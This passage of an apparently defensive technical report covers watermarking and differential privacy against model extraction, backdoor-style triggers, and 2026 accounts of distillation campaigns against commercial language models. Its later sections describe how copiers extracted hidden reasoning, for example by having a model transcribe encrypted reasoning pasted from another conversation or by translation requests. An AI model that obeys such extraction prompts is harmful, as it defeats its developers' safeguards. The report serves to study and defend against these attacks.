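| What the copy learned from | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before RL | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after RL | Llama-3.2-3B, before RL | Llama-3.2-3B, after RL |
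|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Ordinary answers | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low setting | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild setting | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| High setting | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

On the Qwen model, reinforcement learning erased the effect of the low and mild settings. But a model trained without distillation reached 40.3%, so even ordinary answers from the original model had added almost nothing by the end. This is the main reason the spoiled answers were as useful as good ones.

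The Llama results are a better test, because training on ordinary answers added 3.6 points there. The defence worked in this case, as models trained on the spoiled answers ended up less accurate than a model that had not been trained on any answers. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the original model had simply become a worse source, and they acknowledge that the defence can sometimes be effective. Their paper's title is therefore too strong for antidistillation sampling.

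They found a clearer failure in a different defence, in which services show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. A weak model expanded the summaries into full solutions. After reinforcement learning, copies trained on these solutions did about as well on harder maths as copies trained on the full reasoning. All the copies had at most 3 billion parameters, and the experiments covered only maths.

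Javaheri and colleagues remark that rephrasing text often breaks the patterns in it, but they did not test any watermark. Chang and colleagues measured whether reinforcement learning removes an inherited mark. The table shows the share of copies they detected after further training, with a 1% false positive rate and the shortest sequence of words.

| Further training | Test of Chang and colleagues | Older text-only test | Test using the copy's probabilities |
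|---|---|---|---|
| RL on school maths | 100% | 42% | 100% |
| RL on logic puzzles | 100% | 14% | 100% |
| RL on following instructions | 100% | 57% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on multilingual maths | 16% | 34% | 97% |
| Fine-tuning on general reasoning | 1% | 15% | 82% |

Reinforcement learning left the mark intact, perhaps because it barely moved the copies' parameters in the direction linked to the key. But judging by the percentages, each group had only seven or twelve copies. Ordinary fine-tuning on unmarked text hid the mark far more effectively and also improved the copies' maths. After that fine-tuning, the older text-only test did better than the new one but still missed most of the copies.

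The last column shows that the mark was still present in the fine-tuned copies' parameters. But that test used both the copier's training text and the copy's token probabilities, and an owner who suspects that a rival's API is serving a copy would normally have neither.

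## Putting privacy noise and a watermark in the same model

A hospital that sells access to a diagnostic classifier may want to protect its patients' records and recognise stolen copies of the classifier. It could train the classifier with differential privacy and plant a trigger set in it, but these methods interfere with each other. Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one record, while a trigger set works only if the model memorises a few unusual records.

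### How much a private model can learn from one trigger

Suppose the hospital adds 100 triggers to its training data and draws each planted answer at random from ten diagnoses. If it left one trigger out, the model would still give that trigger's planted answer 10% of the time by chance. Differential privacy limits how much including the trigger can raise this rate. Ignoring the tiny δ, the expected watermark success rate cannot exceed either of these values:

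0.1 · e^ε

1 − 0.9 · e^−ε

The upper line applies the definition of differential privacy to the event that the model gives the planted answer, and the lower line to the event that it does not. Together they limit the success rate to at most 16% at ε = 0.5, 27% at ε = 1, 74% at ε = 2 and 96% at ε = 3. A strict privacy guarantee therefore rules out a strong watermark of this kind, but a loose guarantee allows one.

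This limit does not apply in the same way to triggers that share a pattern and a planted answer, because the model can still learn the pattern from the others if one is removed. The guarantee extends to groups of records, but ε grows in proportion to group size. If ε is 3 for a single record, it is 300 for a group of 100, which is too large to limit what the model learns from the group. Whether the model learns the shared pattern then depends on how the owner trains it.

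### Triggers and the teachers' vote

Nobody appears to have tested an owner's watermark in PATE, so this argument is based on how PATE works. Suppose the hospital mixes its 100 triggers with the scans before splitting them among 250 teachers. Each trigger then reaches one teacher, which may learn the planted answer perfectly but still has only one vote. The other 249 have never seen that abstract image. If they spread their votes evenly over the ten diagnoses and the noise has σ = 40, the extra vote raises the planted answer's chance of winning from 10% to about 10.4%. If they agree on another diagnosis, the planted answer almost never wins.

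Defences against data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful records to the training data, use this property deliberately. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) trains models on separate parts of a dataset and takes their majority vote, without noise. Changing one model can reduce the winner's lead by at most two votes, so an attacker facing a lead of 100 has to corrupt at least 50 models. On MNIST, the method guaranteed correct answers for at least half of the test images even if an attacker inserted or deleted 500 training images. The same limit makes it harder for an owner to watermark a model by planting a few triggers.

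The hospital could instead give all 100 triggers to every teacher. If all 250 teachers would otherwise vote for the same wrong diagnosis on a trigger, about 172 of them would have to learn the planted answer for it to win 95% of the time. That seems achievable, since ordinary networks learn triggers easily. If the triggers are public images, giving them to every teacher would not weaken the patients' privacy, because each patient's scan would still affect only one teacher. But if the hospital made the triggers from patients' scans, one scan could change all 250 votes, and the privacy guarantee for that patient would be worthless.

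The student learns only from public inputs and the labels that the teachers give them. If those inputs contain no triggers, the student does not learn the watermark, even if the teachers would vote unanimously for the planted answers. A copier who never sends a trigger misses the watermark for the same reason. The hospital would have to add triggers to the student's inputs and use some of the privacy budget to have the teachers label them. It could get the same result without using any of that budget by writing the planted labels itself, so there is no good reason to pass the watermark through the teachers.

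### A test with attackers' triggers

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) report the nearest experiment in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, though they wanted the triggers to fail. They pasted a small patch onto half of the images in one CIFAR-10 class and relabelled those images as another class. An ordinary model then gave that label to 98.1% of patched test images.

The PATE experiment used 200 teachers and set aside a fifth of the images as the student's public data. If the patched images were spread evenly, each teacher had about ten of them and the student's data included about 500. The planted answer succeeded less often when there were more teachers, when the system required stronger agreement before labelling an image, and when the student received fewer labels. Requiring stronger agreement worked best because it removed many of the patched images and reduced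 accuracy only slightly. PATE suppressed the trigger most effectively without any noise, so most of the suppression came from training the teachers separately and having them vote.

This suggests that a watermark could fail in PATE even when every teacher has seen some triggers. However, an owner could give each teacher many more triggers, and would tune the system to keep the watermark instead of removing it.

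Razmi and colleagues also tested DP-SGD, which achieves differential privacy without teachers by limiting each record's influence on every model update and adding noise. With ε = 1 and patches on 10% or less of the class, the trigger did not work. Ten per cent of a CIFAR-10 class is 500 images, so DP-SGD can prevent a model from learning a pattern even when hundreds of records share it.

### Measured conflicts

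*Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Szyller and Asokan, is the most direct test of combining watermarks with differential privacy. They trained over 1,000 models on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, using DP-SGD with ε = 3. They left out PATE because it needs public data, a requirement they consider unrealistic in many industries, including healthcare.

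They paired DP-SGD with three ways of proving ownership: 100 triggers from an unrelated image collection, radioactive data with 10% of the training images marked, and dataset inference. They then repeated the tests with adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist slightly altered inputs by training on them. The table shows averages over ten runs for the pairs and five for each method alone. The radioactive score measures how much better a model fits the marked images than the unmarked versions, and they counted a score below 0.01 as a failure.

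| Data | Triggers alone | Triggers with DP-SGD | Radioactive score alone | Radioactive score with DP-SGD | Radioactive score with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 36% | 0.284 | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| FashionMNIST | 99% | 30% | 0.191 | 0.110 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97% | 12% | 0.202 | 0.190 | 0.003 |

Under DP-SGD, the triggers' success rates fell by 61 to 85 percentage points, more than twice the 30-point loss that Szyller and Asokan counted as a conflict. The rates also ended well below the 96% that the privacy guarantee allows at ε = 3. Random labels on unusual images produce large training updates. DP-SGD shrinks these updates and adds noise to them, so it suppresses triggers more than its formal guarantee requires.

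Their description of the watermark's performance as "destroyed" is too strong for MNIST and FashionMNIST. An independent model should match about ten of 100 random labels. The probability of matching 36 by chance is about 3 in a trillion, and of matching 30 about 2 in 100 million, so an honest owner could still recognise a stolen model file trained on either collection. The CIFAR-10 mark was gone, since chance would produce 12 matches about 30% of the time, but that model was only 38% accurate, so few people would have wanted to steal it. None of these figures is for an extracted copy, which would probably lose ordinary triggers even without DP-SGD.

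The radioactive data mark remained detectable after training with DP-SGD because thousands of marked images push the model in the same few directions, so the mark does not depend on memorising any one image. Adversarial training removed the mark, probably because it trains a model to ignore small alterations like those that make up the mark.

Triggers had the opposite problem with adversarial training. They kept a success rate of at least 97%, but the model's accuracy on inputs altered to fool it fell from 69% to 51% on FashionMNIST and from 82% to 65% on CIFAR-10.

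Dataset inference worked with both kinds of training, with p-values of 10⁻³⁰ or less. The test relies on traces of private records, but it can still work under differential privacy because it averages over many records, and differential privacy limits only what each one contributes. The test also wrongly flagged an independently trained model whose training data contained similar photographs. Its success under DP-SGD may therefore reflect general features of the data, which the noise is not meant to hide.

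### Adjustments that helped

Szyller and Asokan tried loosening the privacy guarantee, but the triggers' success rate stayed below 50% at all three values of ε. Using more triggers helped somewhat more but did not remove the conflict. Weaker adversarial training resolved its conflict with the triggers on FashionMNIST but not on CIFAR-10, and left the model open to larger alterations.

The best adjustment was to apply DP-SGD only to the main training data and train on the triggers without noise. This restored the trigger success rate to 97% on MNIST and 99% on FashionMNIST with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the rate rose to 67%, which still counted as a conflict by the paper's standard but would be overwhelming evidence that a match was not a coincidence.

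They left open whether the resulting models are still differentially private. They should be, at least for the main training records, because anything computed from a differentially private output without using the private data again adds no privacy loss. This rule is called post-processing. It holds because the new result falls in a given set exactly when the original output falls in a corresponding set, so the original bound already covers it. The usual analysis of DP-SGD covers every intermediate version of the model. An update on public triggers changes such a version without using any private record, and the privacy budget already includes later private updates.

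The triggers get no privacy protection, which does not matter if they are public images, as they were in these experiments. But entangled watermarks and DeepTracer build triggers from the owner's training images. If the model were trained on those images without noise, the privacy guarantee would not cover the people in them.

### Marking the student

The post-processing property also lets the hospital watermark a PATE student without weakening its privacy guarantee. The hospital can add public triggers with planted labels during the student's training or fine-tune the finished student on them, and neither step uses the patients' scans.

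Training the student on triggers might lower its accuracy. One MNIST student in the 2018 PATE experiments learned from only 286 labelled images, so 100 triggers would make up about a quarter of its labelled data. Fine-tuning the trained student on a mixture of triggers and public images labelled by the teachers might do less harm, but this is also untested.

Ordinary triggers would help only if someone stole the student model's file. To mark extracted copies, the hospital could use entangled watermarks, replacing the private images with public ones and sorting them into classes by the teachers' noisy labels. The privacy guarantee would stay the same. It is unknown how much of the watermark would carry over to a copy, because the published tests used models trained directly on labelled data.

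### Marking the answers

The owner can also train the private model first, then use DAWN to plant wrong answers among those it sells. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, tested this order with DP-SGD. They falsified 0.2% of the answers and measured how many of these errors a copy repeated. On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, the model sorted people into those under 30 and everyone else.

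| Data | ε | Accuracy with DP-SGD alone | Accuracy with both | Watermark success in copy, DAWN alone | Watermark success in copy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 1.36 | 86.82% | 86.83% | 100% | 100% |
| UTKFace | 2.89 | 74.07% | 74.62% | 78.10% | 79.05% |

The two methods did not interfere with each other. The privacy noise took effect before DAWN changed any answers, and the copier trained an ordinary network that could memorise the changed answers. The UTKFace percentages are consistent with a test of only about 21 planted answers, so small differences between them mean little. An unmarked UTKFace model matched 13.33% of the planted answers.

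DAWN should work the same way on a PATE student, because the student's answers look like any other model's to someone copying it. If the hospital sells the teachers' answers instead, DAWN's filter must receive only the label that the noisy vote releases. If the filter also used the vote histogram to pick a plausible wrong diagnosis, it would reveal extra information about the scans, which the owner would have to count against the privacy budget. Neural Honeytrace needs similar care because its changes to the answers depend on secret images, which should come from public data.

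Marking the answers is the only one of these combinations that has been tested on copies in published work, but with it the hospital would still have to accept some false diagnoses.

### Predicting which defences conflict

Duddu and colleagues proposed a general rule for how the order of two defences affects whether they conflict. When an owner applies the defences at different stages, the rule predicts a conflict if the earlier one relies on a weakness that the later one removes. Triggers rely on a model's tendency to memorise odd examples, which DP-SGD reduces. DAWN is applied after training, so no later defence removes its mark. When the owner applies both defences at the same stage, the rule predicts a conflict if the later one changes the whole model or dataset.

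The rule correctly predicted 27 of 30 new combinations, compared with 18 for the simpler assumption that defences are compatible whenever they act at different stages. In all three errors, the rule predicted that the combination would work but it failed in the experiments, though further tuning made one of them work. Separately, the rule wrongly predicted that radioactive data would fail under DP-SGD. An owner can use the rule to choose which combinations to test, but not to replace testing.

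Researchers have since built tools for such tests. *Amulet* (2025), a software library, measures how a defence against one risk affects others, and identifies overfitting and memorisation as the main causes of these effects. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested about 700 combinations of defences and found that the results depended on both the stage and the order of defences within it. An owner who adds a third defence, such as adversarial training, would therefore need to test the whole set again.

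Sometimes different organisations apply the two defences. Szyller and Asokan give the example of a training platform that adds its own watermark to customers' models. A hospital that trained a model with DP-SGD on such a platform could weaken the platform's watermark without knowing it was there.

### Privacy for a text model's users

Differential privacy can also limit what a watermark reveals about the people who use a language model. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) presents a watermark that shows roughly how much of a large collection of texts came from a model, but gives only weak evidence about any one text. This hides whether someone used the model, rather than whether a record was in its training data.

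The service uses a secret key to classify each complete response as green or red. It always returns a green response, but returns a red one only with probability e^−ε and otherwise generates another. At ε = 1, if half of the possible responses are green, about 73% of the returned responses will be green. A single green response is weak evidence of the watermark, since unmarked text is green half the time. In one test at this setting, the estimated share of marked texts was typically off by about four percentage points.

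This mark would probably be useless for tracing a copied model. Its key depends on the whole response, so it creates none of the word habits that a copy can learn from a green list. An owner who obtained the copier's collected responses could still recognise them as a group, because 100 of them would contain about 73 green ones instead of 50. An honest customer who published 100 responses under one name could be recognised in the same way, so the privacy guarantee for each text does not hide heavy use of the model.

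## What developers of large models use against copying

Extraction became a government policy issue in 2026, when American developers of large language models accused Chinese competitors of training on the American models' answers. The developers call this a "distillation attack" to distinguish it from legitimate distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats distillation as authorised when a company distils its own models or an open model's licence permits it.

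### The campaigns of 2026

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese companies obtained over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers who spread requests over large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant for copying Claude with those of unrelated customers.

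OpenAI and Google also reported attacks that month. Google described one involving 100,000 queries to its model Gemini, according to Lawfare. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns.

The reported numbers rose in September, when Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises another outlet's report, gives 151 million exchanges for one operation that Anthropic linked to Alibaba, about nine times the February total for all three companies.

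On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the US government's most detailed public account so far.

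Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, but the advisory lists them among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek had already released R1 at the start of 2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so distilling it seems authorised under the Forum's definition. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the published figures do not measure how much China's wider AI sector relies on it.

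China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). A limited search found no public reply from the accused companies, though some may have replied.

### How the companies identified the copiers

Anthropic's evidence in February came from internet addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests, and in some cases from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own services. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns, and Anthropic used the metadata to identify specific researchers. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans.

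In this account, Anthropic did not cite a watermark or any test of the suspect models' behaviour. Anthropic now adds a text watermark to Claude's answers, but it came too late to help because it applies only to models launched from 2 August 2026.

Traffic evidence can reveal copying earlier than a watermark can. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training and therefore before Anthropic could have tested that model for a watermark.

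However, outsiders find such evidence hard to check. On 30 September, OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign against its models and linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for this link and declined to share more "for security reasons". CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment and reported no reply.

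The account records may also matter in court. LawAI thinks a trade secret claim over such attacks is very unlikely to succeed under current law, but that false identities could support a computer fraud claim.

### What the US agencies recommend

The advisory asks American AI companies to take three immediate actions:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, for example by looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.
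2. "Subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers so that the answers are worth less as training data.
3. Share intelligence with other model developers, cloud providers and resellers of access, since a campaign spread across several services may look harmless on each.

The second action is output perturbation, the approach behind *Caliber* and antidistillation sampling. If a company alters answers only for suspected copiers, it spares most honest customers, but any it wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing it. Copiers may notice the altered answers, since the agencies report that they use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures".

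Neither watermarking nor differential privacy is among the three actions.

### Protecting the reasoning

The defences that Anthropic and OpenAI described in late 2026 mostly protect the model's reasoning, the text a large model writes to work out its answer. Customers normally see only a summary of this text. Copiers want the full version because it shows how the model reached its answer, and they have found several ways to get it. DeepSeek, for instance, prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

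OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes how copiers took encrypted reasoning from one conversation, put it into another, and asked the model there to transcribe it in plain text. They didn't need to break the encryption, because the model could read the reasoning. CyberScoop reports that on 24 and 25 July, 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts of this type, about four each. At that rate, a limit on queries per account would hardly have affected them.

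Anthropic and OpenAI both tested how much the full reasoning helps a copy. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* gives Anthropic's result on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) gives OpenAI's results on two cybersecurity tests, measured after the copies had some reinforcement learning. The token counts show how much reasoning the copy could use.

| Test | Copy trained on summaries | Copy trained on full reasoning |
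|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.8% | 80.4% |
| ExploitBench, about 520,000 tokens | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, about 520,000 tokens | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench, about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |

Full reasoning helped in three of the four comparisons, but a copier limited to summaries still got a capable model. Without that model's score before distillation, it is unclear how much of its capability came from the original. A copier might also narrow the gap by expanding the summaries into full solutions, which worked in smaller experiments by Javaheri and colleagues.

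### Anthropic's defences

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites "early evidence" that new methods cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the measure as the number of "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", so the figure does not show that copiers collected fewer ordinary answers. It also depends on how well Anthropic recognises extraction, since the company cannot count attempts it does not detect.

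Anthropic uses three kinds of defence against copying. First, it restricts access to its models' reasoning. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, and older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones. Second, a two-stage classifier screens for attempts to extract reasoning, such as a request to translate it into another language, and blocks them. Third, accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits and have to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after an attack began.

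Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, it could still wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests, and customers have to pay for those too. Some developers had to change their software because of the limits on editing. Companies that sell by the token also have a financial reason not to block copiers. Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue by refusing copiers' business, which amounted to trillions of tokens.

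### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, describes a similar mixture of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their reasoning and uses classifiers to check inputs and outputs. The output checks cover the instructions a model sends to external tools, where a copier could otherwise hide the reasoning. The service also ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards the reasoning if someone edits an earlier message.

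In OpenAI's internal tests, other AI models attacked the system and adapted their methods. 日本時事新聞 reports that the attacking models obtained reasoning from earlier questions 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and its original defences, and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and the new defences. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The model changed along with the defences, so the defences may not account for all of the improvement. OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, but did not publish a false positive rate.

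This also causes problems for honest developers. Many programs shorten old messages to save money, but doing so now makes the service discard the later reasoning. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding the reasoning at all, arguing that customers pay for those tokens and that the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

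### What the companies may not have disclosed

Neither 日本時事新聞 nor 许 mentions PATE or a watermark among these defences. That is only weak evidence that the companies do not use them. A watermark is harder to remove if copiers don't know it exists, so a company has good reason not to disclose one. In February, Anthropic was also developing "model-level safeguards" to make Claude's answers less useful to copiers without affecting honest customers, but it gave no details of how they would work.

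Developers are less likely to be using PATE across a whole general-purpose model without disclosing it, because doing so would be very expensive and would make the product worse.

### Why PATE fits large models poorly

If a developer split its training text among 250 teachers, each would learn from 0.4% of the text. A fact that appeared in only one document would reach only one teacher, which has one of the 250 votes. Generating each token of an answer would require running all 250 models.

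The vote also works badly with a large vocabulary. With ten classes, noise of σ = 40 almost never changes the result of a unanimous vote. With 50,000 possible tokens, however, the noise could lift any of the 49,999 others above the right one, and the bound on the probability of a wrong token rises to about 25%. Shortening the list of candidates first, as SeqPATE does, lowers this bound.

The privacy budget is a more serious obstacle. With σ = 40 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a budget of ε = 10 covers about 2,500 votes if each is counted at its worst-case privacy loss. At one vote per token, that is about a dozen 200-token replies, shared among all customers. If the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report also averaged 200 tokens, supplying them within the same budget would require raising σ to about 45,000. The developer would then need hundreds of thousands of teachers, even if they all agreed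 on every token.

If the developer sold access to a student model, these limits would not apply to the copier either, as with the hospital's classifier. PATE makes more sense for a narrow task based on sensitive records, such as sorting patients' messages, where the aim is to protect the patients.

### Where a watermark could help

Watermarks fit large models better, since Anthropic already adds one to Claude's text, but tracing a copy to one account would be difficult. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. A scheme like DAWN, with one planted answer in a thousand, would therefore give most accounts one planted answer or none. Anthropic would first have to group related accounts, using the same traffic data that already identifies the copier.

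A watermark would be more useful where traffic data can't reveal the copying. ClawBeat reports that some copiers bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. The company that serves those conversations sees only ordinary customers, but a watermark in the text would remain after resale.

The test for an inherited mark could also be stronger here than in most studies. An owner usually has neither the copier's training text nor the copy's token probabilities. But a developer that has identified the fraudulent accounts may still have the answers it sent them, and some of the accused companies, including Moonshot, publish their models' parameters, from which anyone can calculate the probabilities. With both the answers and the probabilities, the test of Sander and colleagues could detect marked text even if it made up only a small share of the copy's training data.

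Real copies would be harder to test than those in that study. A mark based on several preceding tokens may not transfer at all, and later training on unmarked text can hide a mark that does transfer. The lists in the advisory suggest that the copiers combined answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which would dilute each company's mark. DeepSeek used some of its requests to have Claude grade answers, and a mark in Claude's writing would not transfer through grades.

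An innocent developer's model could also pick up traces of the mark by training on public web pages that contain Claude's writing. Anthropic would need to measure how strongly the mark appears in such models before using a match to accuse anyone.
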